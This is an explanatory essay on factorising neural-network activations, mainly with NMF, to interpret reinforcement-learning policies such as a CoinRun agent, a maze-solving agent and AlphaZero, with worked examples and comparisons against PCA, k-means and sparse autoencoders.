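# Factorising neural network activations to locate where a learned policy does its work

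## Policies, activations and what a factorisation is asked to find

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The program's policy is the function that maps an observation to a probability for each available action. This function is usually a neural network, which relies on a large set of learned numbers rather than written rules. One way to study such a policy from the inside is to factorise the network's activations, the numbers it computes in response to an observation. An analyst records the activations for many observations, arranges them as a matrix and uses routine mathematics to approximate the matrix with a handful of recurring patterns. Some researchers interpret these patterns as the parts of the computation that determine the action probabilities. That interpretation is a claim about cause and effect, so it needs evidence beyond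 the approximation itself.

### A policy from the inside

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past saws and enemies towards a coin. A small agent for this game has a network that takes one 64-by-64 colour image of the screen and outputs ten numbers. Nine determine the probabilities of the nine possible actions. The tenth is the value function, which estimates future reward from the current image. Only the coin brings a reward, so this is roughly the chance of finishing the level. Both outputs use the same layers, but a part of the network may matter a lot for the value estimate and hardly at all for the next action.

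The network's layers lie between the image and the outputs, and each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before. Layers are made of units. In a fully connected layer, a unit is one neuron, which adds up the previous layer's outputs using learned weights and, in a very common design, turns any negative total into zero. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a channel, which applies the same few weights across the whole image and produces a grid of numbers, one per position. An activation is a number that a unit outputs for a given input. A channel that responds to coins would have high activations where there is a coin and low activations elsewhere.

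Behaviour alone often does not show what an agent is pursuing. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that another group had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze, so heading for the cheese and heading for the top-right corner earned much the same reward. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and to the corner in others. Three distances measured in the maze predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would.

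The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, and in 11 of them the activations tracked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze and checked whether the most likely move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels pass the cheese's position on to the output, along with a little other information. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards a location the researchers had chosen. But moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more strongly than any of their edits, which suggests that they had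 not found all the cheese-seeking circuits.

An engineer who knows which units carry a goal can monitor them while the agent runs, or change them. For example, if a few units in the platform-game agent detect saws and do nothing else, the engineer can remove saw-detection without affecting how the agent jumps or avoids enemies. But the same edit would damage the agent's behaviour generally if those units contributed to everything it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer trained networks, lists monitoring, editing and predicting behaviour in unseen situations among the field's aims.

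Mini and colleagues picked out their 11 channels by eye, which is feasible with 128 channels and one suspected goal. Factorisation is meant to sort the channels without a guess about what to look for.

### From recordings to parts

The factorisation starts from the activation matrix $X$, with situations as rows and units as columns. A situation can be a whole observation, but in a convolutional layer it is usually a single position within one, because each position has its own full set of channel values. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examines a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Each layer studied has 256 non-negative channel values for every square of the board, so stacking 10,000 randomly selected inputs, with 64 squares each, gives a matrix of 640,000 rows and 256 columns. According to the paper, the architecture favours a match between a row and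 its square but does not enforce one, so activations at one square may carry information about another.

A low-rank factorisation replaces $X$ by the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$X \approx WH, \qquad X_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} W_{ik}H_{kj}.$$

Each of the $r$ rows of $H$ is a factor, a pattern across the units. Each entry of $W$ is a coefficient that gives the strength of one factor in one situation. The analyst sets the rank $r$ well below the number of units, so the factorisation describes every recorded situation as a mixture of the same few patterns in different amounts.

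The choice of factorisation method matters because two solutions can fit the same activations equally well while one describes them better. Suppose four units respond (2, 1, 0, 0) to a coin, (0, 0, 3, 3) to an enemy, and (2, 1, 3, 3) when both are on the screen. Two factors reproduce all three responses exactly: (2, 1, 0, 0), with coefficients 1, 0 and 1, and (0, 0, 1, 1), with coefficients 0, 3 and 3. If subtraction is allowed, the pair (2, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) also fits exactly, with the coin response equal to the first pattern minus the second. This second solution is a worse description because it represents a lone coin as a blend of coin and enemy minus the enemy.

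Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids the subtraction. It admits no negative entry in $W$ or $H$, so patterns can pile up but never cancel. Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, made the classic case for it. They reduced 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, to 49 patterns and compared the result with those of two older methods. Principal component analysis, which permits negative numbers, returned distorted whole faces that add and subtract in complicated ways. Vector quantisation, which assigns each photograph to exactly one pattern, returned 49 typical whole faces. The NMF patterns were local. They resembled mouths, noses and other pieces of a face, in several versions, and any given photograph used some of them and left the rest at zero. This is a parts-based representation: the whole is a sum of parts, and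 an absent part contributes nothing. (Lee and Seung put the photographs in columns, so that their $W$ holds the patterns that $H$ holds here.)

Their other demonstration may be more instructive for neural networks. NMF, applied to the word counts of 30,991 encyclopedia articles, placed "lead" in one pattern with "copper" and "steel" and in another with "person", "rules" and "law". A unit in a network can be ambiguous in the same way, and Sharkey and colleagues recount how researchers gave up on reading networks neuron by neuron after finding that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature. A factorisation allows for this ambiguity by letting one unit take part in several patterns.

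Lee and Seung did not claim that NMF finds parts in all data, or that non-negativity is enough by itself. Their faces were frontal views, aligned by hand, so that every nose fell on roughly the same pixels. Whether a policy's activations are as regular has to be tested. Researchers who apply NMF to activations hope, as Sharkey and colleagues put it, that structure in the activations corresponds to structure in the computation. Sharkey and colleagues also note that by January 2025 NMF was no longer a leading tool for language models. Methods of its family cannot return more patterns than a layer has units, and a network may store more features than that. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a far larger dictionary of patterns, had become the popular choice, though they also work from activations and so depend on much of the same assumption.

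### Three questions about a group of units

Suppose a factorisation returns a pattern in which three units stand out. The pattern shows that these units are active together, at least in the recorded situations. To find out what their shared activity represents, someone has to compare the coefficients with what was on the screen. Finding out which units the chosen action depends on requires tracing or altering the computation that runs from the units to the action, because a recording of the units alone does not contain that computation.

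A car illustrates the difference. In a log of its signals over a week of driving, the brake lights and the pressure in the brake lines rise and fall together, so a factorisation would correctly put them into one pattern. This pattern is easy to name as the driver braking, but the pressure is what slows the car, which would stop just as well with the bulbs removed. Other patterns are harder to name. Headlights and wipers also tend to go on together, and one cannot tell from the log alone whether that pattern stands for rain, dusk in November or a habit of this driver. The car may also be unable to move without a component that draws the same current all week and therefore belongs to no changing pattern.

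*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied a version of this test to a machine that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording simulated the 3,510-transistor chip of an early video game console and applied standard neuroscience methods to it while it started up three games. NMF on the activity during Space Invaders gave six factors. Some followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Although the grouping was sound and the labels were correct, the factors gave little insight into how the chip processes information.

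Other methods were more misleading. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the five that Jonas and Kording show are not directly related to it. Removing transistors one at a time identified some that were necessary for only one game. These transistors implement simple general functions, such as addition, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". A correct finding that a behaviour depends on a component can therefore still suggest the wrong function for that component. It is unclear how far this applies to trained policies. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start-up phase, a narrow range of behaviour, and they acknowledge that a processor differs from a brain. A processor may also be an unusually hard case because it is built to run any program on a few shared circuits.

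Neural networks offer a more direct measurement. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, kept the 249 that reached 80 per cent accuracy, and grouped the units of each hidden layer by several measures of similarity. One measure is the covariance of two units' activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ over $K$ inputs:

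$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\right|.$$

Another compares the effects of the two units on the network's outputs $y_m$:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m}\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_j}\right|,$$

with the derivatives taken at input $x_k$. Covariance is high when two units vary together across inputs. The output measure is high when nudging either unit moves the outputs along the same line. The team had expected the measures to agree. Groupings based on activity or on sensitivity to the input did largely agree with one another, as did groupings based on downstream effect, but between these two families there was little agreement about which units belong together. Nor did training close the gap. It was already there in untrained networks, and training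 narrowed it only slightly. Digit classifiers with 64 units per hidden layer are a long way from a game-playing policy, so the size of the mismatch may well differ there. The reason to expect some mismatch remains, since the two formulas measure different things.

Co-activity can show which units of a policy cluster together, but it cannot establish whether the policy's decisions depend on those clusters. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) nevertheless links units by their joint activity, describes the dense clusters as functional modules and takes them to reveal how parts of the network contribute to safe decisions.

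### Two senses of "module"

"Module" has a structural sense and a functional one. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, describe structural modularity as the presence of communities of nodes with denser connections within them than between them. One can establish this from the weights without running the network. Functional modularity means that components show some independence and specialisation in what they do. An intervention can test for this, because disturbing a group of such components should change one ability and leave the others as they were. A module in the full sense is a group of units that performs a distinguishable function and depends little on the rest of the network. NMF computes factors from activity, without using the weights or any intervention, so a factor does not automatically meet either part of this definition.

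In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) controlled the wiring of a toy network and found that structural modularity does not in general guarantee specialised function. In their setup, specialisation emerged only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network's resources were limited.

Soligo and colleagues had more success in small grid worlds. They penalised long connections during training, which produced policies with distinct groups of units for movement along each axis, and they altered weights to check what each group did. But in a task where the agent had to walk to the right one of two keys, both groups kept using the input that identifies the target key, however strong the penalty. Movement along either axis requires that information, so the agent would have failed the task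 if the groups had been completely separate.

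## Preparing the activations and factorising them

To factorise a policy's activations, an analyst chooses a layer, runs the agent, records the layer's output and arranges the recordings as a matrix. The analyst then deals with any negative values, picks a rank, runs the algorithm and checks the remaining error. The algorithm is the most standardised step, but the other choices determine much of the result, and a poor one can make a network look as if it had no interpretable parts. For example, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* leaves most factors in the later layers unexplained, and gives the wrong choice of rank, 36 factors per layer, as one possible reason.

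### Choosing and recording a layer

The layer a factor comes from limits what it can represent. A convolutional layer combines values only from neighbouring positions, so information needs several layers to cross an image or a board. In AlphaZero's first layer, one factor covers diagonal moves of three squares or fewer, because the network needs further layers to compute longer ones. In the CoinRun agent, patterns in the third of five convolutional layers correspond to objects such as coins and saws, but patterns in the other layers are much harder to interpret.

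The CoinRun network also has no connections that skip a layer, so everything the policy uses has to pass through the third layer. Many larger networks have such connections. They carry a running sum forward, and each layer adds its output to that sum. An analyst who records only one layer's output can miss information that bypasses that layer.

The recording itself is simple. The agent plays, and the analyst saves the layer's output from time to time. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a few thousand frames spread over many episodes are worth more than the same number in a row. (The choice of situations also affects whether the data determine the factors at all.)

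For a convolutional layer, the analyst then flattens the recordings so that each position has its own row, as in the AlphaZero matrix. Shuffling the rows of $X$ only shuffles the rows of $W$ in the same way and leaves $H$ unchanged, so the factors cannot depend on which square a row came from, which rows belong to the same board, which squares were neighbours or which frame came earlier. An enemy standing just to the left of the agent can therefore become a factor only if the network has already encoded that relation in the channels at a single position. If the analyst keeps an index of the rows, they can reshape a column of $W$ into a map of the board after the factorisation.

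Flattening also forces every position to use the same factors. CoinRun displays the agent's horizontal velocity as a shade of grey in the top-left corner of the screen. One factor in the third layer responds both to coins and to the white square that appears in that corner when the agent is moving right at full speed, because the layer represents both in the same channels.

The alternative is to give each observation one row and each combination of position and channel its own column. For AlphaZero, this would turn a 640,000 × 256 matrix into a 10,000 × 16,384 matrix. Every factor then includes position, but the same threat on two different squares counts as two unrelated patterns, and there are far fewer rows from which to learn them.

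### Dealing with negative values

NMF needs a matrix without negative entries. Many layers end in a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, so recordings taken after the rectifier need no treatment. Negative entries arise when the analyst records before the rectifier, when the network uses a smoother activation function that lets some negative values through, or when the matrix holds attributions instead of activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider classical NMF unsuitable for neural network activations for this reason and warn that preprocessing may distort the structure of the data. This objection is serious for language models but much weaker for AlphaZero or the CoinRun agent, whose recorded layers contain no negative values.

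Suppose two units output 3 and −2. Rectifying changes these values to 3 and 0. This is harmless if the network applies a rectifier next, since that would set the −2 to 0 anyway. Otherwise, the next layer receives the −2, and the analyst has deleted information that the network can use.

Splitting keeps the −2 by storing positive and negative parts separately, which doubles the size of the matrix. If the negative parts become extra columns, (3, −2) becomes (3, 0, 0, 2), and a single factor can record that one unit was high while the other was low. However, a factor may then give weight to both the positive and the negative part of the same unit, which no actual activation can have at once. If the negative parts become extra rows, (3, −2) becomes two separate rows, (3, 0) and (0, 2). The factorisation doesn't link these rows, so an opposed pattern can come back as two unrelated factors. Extra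 rows make more sense for attributions, where the sign shows whether the output was raised or lowered, and the CoinRun researchers stacked theirs this way.

Semi-NMF avoids both manipulations. It keeps the signs of the data and allows negative entries in the factors, but the coefficients must still be zero or more.

### The objective and the multiplicative updates

A small matrix with a known answer makes the algorithm easier to follow. Let one group of units have the pattern (2, 1, 0, 0) and another the pattern (0, 0, 1, 3), and let six situations contain them in different amounts:

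$$
X=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\4&2&0&0\\0&0&1&3\\0&0&2&6\\2&1&1&3\\4&2&1&3\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\\0&2\\1&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&3\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The algorithm receives only $X$ and the rank, here 2. It looks for the non-negative $W$ and $H$ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

$$\min_{W\ge 0,\;H\ge 0}\ \|X-WH\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j}\big(X_{ij}-(WH)_{ij}\big)^2 .$$

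Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave the standard way to do this. The program fills $W$ and $H$ with positive starting values and then alternates between two updates:

$$H\leftarrow H\odot\frac{W^{\top}X}{W^{\top}WH},\qquad W\leftarrow W\odot\frac{XH^{\top}}{WHH^{\top}} .$$

The multiplication $\odot$ and the division act entry by entry. In the update for $H$, the numerator compares each factor's coefficients with the data, and the denominator compares them with the current reconstruction. An entry shrinks where the reconstruction is too large, because the ratio falls below one, and grows where the reconstruction is too small. No entry can become negative, because the formulas only multiply and divide nonnegative numbers.

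The updates are ordinary gradient descent with an unusual step size. Half the squared error has the gradient $W^{\top}WH-W^{\top}X$ with respect to $H$, so a descent step with a separate step size $\eta$ for each entry is

$$H\leftarrow H+\eta\odot\big(W^{\top}X-W^{\top}WH\big).$$

Setting $\eta=H/(W^{\top}WH)$ cancels the subtraction and leaves the multiplicative rule.

Suppose $W$ already holds the right coefficients for the matrix above and every entry of $H$ starts at 1. The squared error is then 54. The first update of $H$ gives (1.54, 0.77, 0.23, 0.69) and (0.60, 0.30, 0.70, 2.10), and the error drops to 11.2. The second gives (1.79, 0.90, 0.16, 0.47) and (0.41, 0.20, 0.88, 2.63), and the error drops to 3.7. The two groups separate quickly at first, and the entries that should be zero shrink towards it but never reach it. In a real run $W$ is unknown too, and convergence takes longer.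 Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, ran 5,000 iterations to extract 49 factors from 13,232 photographs of faces.

Lee and Seung proved that no update increases the error. Their proof uses an auxiliary function that equals the error at the current values and is never below it elsewhere, so a step that lowers this function cannot raise the error. They also gave a version of the algorithm for a different measure of error, the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the work on AlphaZero minimises the squared error.

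### Why the answer is only a local optimum

The error can settle at a poor value even if it never rises. With $H$ fixed, the error is a convex function of $W$, so every local minimum is also a global one, and the same holds for $H$ with $W$ fixed. The error is not convex in $W$ and $H$ together, a difficulty that *Non-negative matrix factorization using the R package nnmf* (2026) describes as inherent in the method.

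In the example with six situations, swapping the two factors and the corresponding columns of $W$ gives another perfect solution. Halfway between the two solutions, both factors are (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5), and the squared error is about 41, a third of the sum of squares of the whole matrix. The function is therefore not convex, because the halfway point would otherwise be a perfect solution too. Good solutions lie at separate minima, and a run's starting values determine which minimum it reaches.

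A program can also get stuck at a point that isn't a local minimum. If two factors start out identical, with identical coefficients, the formulas change both in the same way, so they stay identical. In this example the run would end at the best fit with one factor, which has a squared error of 36.5, even though a perfect fit exists. Values that start at exactly zero also stay there, because the formulas update them by multiplication. Projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then replaces negative entries with zero, doesn't have this second problem.

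Random starting values make an exact tie very unlikely, but they do not guarantee the best solution. *Convex Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* contrasts NMF with principal component analysis (PCA), which a routine calculation solves exactly. NMF is NP-hard, so no known algorithm finds the best solution efficiently in every case. Analysts therefore run the algorithm from several starts and keep the result with the lowest error, or construct a start that is likely to be good. *FACE* (2025), which applies NMF to image classifiers, takes its starting values from a singular value decomposition (SVD), the calculation behind PCA. The starting point matters enough that *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) compares its algorithm with 81 baselines, which are nine existing algorithms each run from nine kinds of start.

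### Semi-NMF and the sparsity step

Ding, Li and Jordan (2010), in *Convex and semi-nonnegative matrix factorizations*, introduced semi-NMF for data of mixed sign. It minimises the same squared error under the single constraint $W\ge 0$. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, apply it to language models and alternate between two steps. With $W$ fixed, nothing restricts $H$, so ordinary least squares gives the answer in one calculation:

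$$H\leftarrow (W^{\top}W+\lambda I)^{-1}W^{\top}X .$$

The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse well behaved when two columns of $W$ are nearly the same. With $H$ fixed, the coefficients follow a multiplicative rule that treats positive and negative terms separately:

$$W\leftarrow W\odot\sqrt{\frac{[XH^{\top}]_{+}+W[HH^{\top}]_{-}}{[XH^{\top}]_{-}+W[HH^{\top}]_{+}}} .$$

Here $[M]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix $M$ and sets the rest to zero, and $[M]_-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the rest to zero. Everything under the root is non-negative, so $W$ stays non-negative. A positive coefficient stops changing when the numerator equals the denominator, which rearranges to $XH^{\top}=WHH^{\top}$, the condition for the gradient to be zero.

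Semi-NMF is a weak constraint. Gillis and Kumar, in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that the best semi-NMF with $r$ factors has a smaller error than the best unconstrained factorisation with $r-1$. It can be no worse because any unconstrained factorisation with $r-1$ factors can be turned into a semi-NMF with $r$. The analyst adds one factor, with zero coefficients, equal to minus the sum of the others. All $r$ factors now add up to zero, so raising every coefficient in a row of $W$ by the same amount leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and the analyst can raise each row until no coefficient is negative. Semi-NMF therefore needs at most one extra factor to match an unconstrained fit, and a close semi-NMF fit is very little evidence that the activations are sums of parts.

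The six situations show the same weakness. The factors (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3) are a valid semi-NMF solution, but so are (2, 1, −1, −3) and (0, 0, 1, 3), with coefficients (1, 1), (2, 2), (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 3). In the second solution, the first two situations appear to contain both factors, even though only the first two units are active in them.

Shafran and colleagues add a sparsity condition that can rule out such solutions. After each training step, a winner-take-all operation keeps the 1 per cent of entries in each factor with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. For the small language model GPT-2 they keep 5 per cent, because its layers have fewer units. If each toy factor may keep two entries, (2, 1, 0, 0) is unchanged, but (2, 1, −1, −3) loses two entries and no longer fits. The trimmed $H$ is no longer the least-squares solution, so the error may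 rise between steps.

The proportion to keep is a judgement. Shafran and colleagues compared 1, 5 and 10 per cent in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and call 1 per cent optimal on both of their measures. Keeping 1 per cent scored highest for steering the model's text with a factor at all five layers they tested. But keeping 10 per cent scored higher for distinguishing text about a concept from neutral text at four of six layers, although the differences were small compared with the variation among factors.

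In their comparison, starting values based on k-means clustering, an SVD and random numbers led to similar average scores, after an average of 1,484, 2,474 and 3,325 iterations respectively. This is somewhat reassuring, but similar average scores do not establish that the three starts produced the same factors.

Papers use different letters for the same factorisation, and several put situations in columns instead of rows. The table converts their notation to $X\approx WH$, with situations as the rows of $X$.

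| Work | Its formula | $W$ here | $H$ here |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* | $\hat Z\approx\Omega F$ | $\Omega$ | $F$ |
| *FACE* | $A\approx UW^{\top}$ | $U$ | $W^{\top}$ |
| Fu and colleagues | $X\approx WH^{\top}$ | $H$ | $W^{\top}$ |
| Ding and colleagues | $X\approx FG^{\top}$ | $G$ | $F^{\top}$ |
| Gillis and Kumar | $M\approx UV$ | $V^{\top}$ | $U^{\top}$ |
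| Shafran and colleagues | $A\approx ZY$ | $Y^{\top}$ | $Z^{\top}$ |
| Barez and colleagues | $H\approx WA$ | $A^{\top}$ | $W^{\top}$ |

### What other methods would find in the same matrix

PCA, k-means and sparse autoencoders also approximate $X$ by a product of coefficients and patterns. They constrain the two matrices differently from NMF, which changes what they can recover.

An SVD of the six situations, without subtracting column averages, gives (0.48, 0.24, 0.27, 0.80) as its leading direction. This direction accounts for 70 per cent of the sum of squares and mixes the two groups, because it has to fit all the situations as well as a single direction can. The next direction must be at right angles to it, and two directions without negative entries can be at right angles only if they share no units. Since the leading direction includes all four units, the next one must have mixed signs.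 It is (0.76, 0.38, −0.17, −0.51), which contrasts the groups.

Standard PCA first subtracts each column's average. Here, this makes the first direction a contrast between units, (−0.54, −0.27, 0.25, 0.76), and the second a blend of all four. With or without this subtraction, the two directions together reproduce the data perfectly (once any subtracted averages are added back), but neither direction corresponds to a single group of units. PCA is still a useful check because no other method with the same number of factors can have a smaller squared error on the same matrix.

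K-means assigns each situation to one cluster and describes it by the cluster's average. In $X\approx WH$, each row of $W$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With two clusters, the situations that contain both groups have to join situations that contain only one, so at least one average is a blend. With three clusters, the mixed situations form their own cluster with the average (3, 1.5, 1, 3), but K-means treats this cluster as a third type of situation without identifying it as a combination of the other two. This may suit a policy that has separate modes, but it is unsuitable for a screen that shows a coin and an enemy at once.

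*On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2005) emphasises that NMF is a softer form of clustering. It also shows why it matters whether the columns of $W$ are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. Since the columns have no negative entries, two of them can be orthogonal only if every product of their matching entries is zero. No situation can then have two factors at once, and soft clustering becomes hard clustering. Without orthogonality, NMF at rank 2 recovers both groups in the example, including their joint presence in (2, 1, 1, 3) and (4, 2, 1, 3).

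A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the coefficients with a further part, an encoder:

$$w=\mathrm{ReLU}(xE+b),\qquad x\approx wH,$$

where $x$ is one row of $X$, $w$ the matching row of $W$, $E$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and ReLU is the rectifier. (Many versions add a constant to the reconstruction.) Training reduces the error and also keeps the number or the total size of active coefficients small. The encoder has no counterpart in NMF, as *Audible Networks* (2025) explains for non-negative autoencoders in general. NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem to find the coefficients of a new situation, whereas an SAE needs one pass through the encoder.

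The encoder also limits which coefficients are possible. The situation (2, 1, 1, 3) lies halfway between (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 6). Before rectification, an encoder output at the midpoint is the average of its values at the two endpoints, so an SAE of this form cannot have a coefficient that is active for this combination but zero at both endpoints. K-SVD, an older method that Barez and colleagues recommend as a baseline for small sets of activations, avoids this restriction by learning a sparse dictionary without an encoder, but it takes longer to process new data.

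| Method | Constraint | Result for the six situations |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | directions at right angles, signs free | a blend of the groups and a contrast between them |
| K-means | one cluster per situation | averages, with combinations blended in or treated as a separate type |
| NMF | no negative entry in $W$ or $H$ | the two groups |
| Semi-NMF | no negative entry in $W$ | the two groups, or mixtures that fit equally well |
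| SAE | encoder computes the coefficients, few active at once | the two groups if it has two dictionary entries, possibly other patterns if it has more |

The matrix suits NMF because it consists of two non-negative parts that share no units. If the true patterns were opposed, with some units rising as others fall, the contrast from PCA could describe them better. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about independent component analysis, which can recover patterns whose strengths are statistically independent. Each method describes data well when the data meet its assumption, but it returns factors even when they don't.

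### More features than units

The main attraction of SAEs is that they can have more factors than the layer has units. For example, a layer with two units might represent three features by the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). NMF at rank 2 can reproduce all three with the factors (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it then represents the third feature as the other two occurring together, and $W$ does not distinguish the two cases. With $r$ factors, at most $r$ features can have their own factor, and the rest have to appear as mixtures.

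Adding a third factor to NMF does not solve the problem. The activation (1, 1) could then be one unit of the new factor, one unit of each of the others, or a mixture of these. All have zero error, so the objective does not distinguish between them. An SAE favours few active coefficients, so it uses the new factor alone. That is correct if the first two features rarely occur together, but not if they often do. SAEs therefore replace the limit on the number of features with an assumption about how sparsely features occur.

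How much the limit matters depends on the network. The CoinRun agent's convolutional layers after the first have 32 channels each, and the game has a handful of object types, so there may well be fewer features than units. This is much less plausible for a language model.

SAEs also need more data and more tuning. Shafran and colleagues trained SAEs with 100 dictionary entries on data from only 200 sentences, the same data they used for semi-NMF. Weak sparsity settings made coefficients active too often, and strong ones left many entries never active. They trained 252 SAEs and evaluated 2,520 saved versions to get their baselines. Semi-NMF was much easier to use at this scale, but they did not test it with 500 factors or more. Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited.

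### Choosing the rank and inspecting the error

The algorithm needs a rank before it starts, so in practice analysts run it at several ranks and compare. The simplest comparison uses the reconstruction error as a share of the sum of squares:

$$e(r)=\frac{\|X-WH\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

For the six situations, $e(1)$ is 30 per cent and $e(2)$ is zero, so rank 2 is the obvious choice. Recorded activations, however, contain noise and weaker patterns, so the error keeps falling as the rank grows and may show no clear bend. The error also doesn't reveal when the rank is too high. At rank 4, each of the four units can be its own factor, with $W=X$, which brings the error to zero even though the factorisation has found nothing.

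Held-out error is a better guide. The analyst finds $H$ from some episodes, keeps it fixed and solves for non-negative coefficients in the others. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* gives this calculation as a way of describing new positions. The error shows whether the patterns carry over to new situations, but it still penalises high ranks too little, because the new coefficients are fitted to the same activations used to measure it. A stricter version also hides some units. If the activations in a new situation are (2, 1, 1, ?), the three visible units imply the coefficients (1, 1) at rank 2, which predict 3 for the hidden unit. At rank 4, with one factor per unit, the visible units carry no information about the hidden one, so the test reveals that the solution is trivial.

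A third criterion is agreement between runs, because a factor that depends on the random start probably does not describe the network. The analyst repeats the factorisation from different random starts, pairs up the factors of two runs so that the pairs are as similar as possible, and averages their cosine similarity, $h\cdot h'/(\|h\|\,\|h'\|)$. In the example, every perfect solution at rank 2 contains the same two groups. At rank 3, one run may return a second copy of (2, 1, 0, 0) as its extra factor and another may return the blend (2, 1, 1, 3). Both solutions fit perfectly, but their extra factors have a cosine similarity of only 0.58. Starting every run from the same SVD guarantees perfect agreement, so that agreement is not evidence about the network. Agreement between random starts is more informative, though it may only reflect a strong regularity in the recorded game.

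The three criteria can disagree, and there may be no single correct rank. Shafran and colleagues took the factors from a language model and factorised them again at smaller and smaller ranks, and patterns for particular days merged into broader ones such as the weekend. A policy could have a similar hierarchy, with one factor for all hazards at a low rank and separate factors for saws and enemies at a higher one. It also seems unlikely that all 20 layers of AlphaZero contain 36 patterns each. Reporting which factors persist across a range of ranks is more informative than justifying a single rank.

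Whatever the rank, the analyst should break the error down by unit and by situation. Squared error gives most weight to large activations. In the six situations, the fourth unit accounts for 63 of the total sum of squares of 120 and the third for only 7, so a factorisation could ignore the third unit and still reproduce 94 per cent of the total. Dividing each column by its standard deviation evens out the weights without creating negative entries, whereas subtracting the mean would create them. But rescaling gives a unit with tiny, noisy activations as much weight as any other, so it is worth comparing the factors with and without rescaling. Situations with a large error are also worth checking, because a rare event contributes few rows and may have no factor of its own.

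Even a small, evenly spread error can change the network's output, because the next layer may respond strongly to a direction in which the activations vary little. *FACE* notes that the reconstructed activations $WH$ may lead a classifier to significantly different predictions, and it adds a term to the objective to prevent this. For a policy, the analyst can check for this effect by replacing $X$ with $WH$, running the remaining layers and comparing the action probabilities with the original ones. If they change greatly, the factorisation has left out something the policy depends on, even if $WH$ fits $X$ closely.

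## When the data determine the factors

A factorisation that reproduces a layer's activations exactly can still describe the layer wrongly, because a different set of factors may reproduce them just as well. Whether this can happen depends on how the network combines its parts and on which situations the analyst records.

### What NMF assumes about a layer

NMF treats the activity in each situation as a sum of parts. Suppose a coin produces the activations (2, 1, 0, 0) and an enemy produces (0, 0, 1, 3), so together they should give (2, 1, 1, 3). If the network also has a fifth unit that responds only when a coin and an enemy appear together, no sum of the two patterns reproduces that unit's activity. The factorisation then leaves an error or uses a third factor for the combination, and the analyst may look for a third object that isn't there.

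The parts must also never cancel one another. Suppose an enemy halves the response to a coin, so that the two together give (1, 0.5, 1, 3). NMF fits this perfectly as half the coin factor plus the full enemy factor. The analyst sees a weak coin response but can't tell that the enemy suppressed it. A rectifier makes suppression easy to miss because it sets negative values to zero, so a pattern that would push the coin units below zero leaves no trace when there is no coin.

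The data must contain few parts, no more than the number of factors. Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, note that NMF with too many factors has too many free parameters and typically overfits. Most uniqueness theorems also assume that the number of factors equals the algebraic rank of the matrix, so they do not cover a factorisation with a redundant factor.

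Each part must be a single direction, meaning one fixed pattern that only gets stronger or weaker. A saw might break this assumption if some units respond to it at a distance and others when it is close. NMF would then need several factors for the saw, none of which represents it at every distance. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) relaxes the assumption for language models by using mixtures of factor analysers. These divide the space of activations into regions and give each region $c$ its own centre $\mu_c$ and a few directions, the rows of $L_c$:

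$$x\approx \mu_c+zL_c .$$

The short vector $z$ locates the activation within its region.

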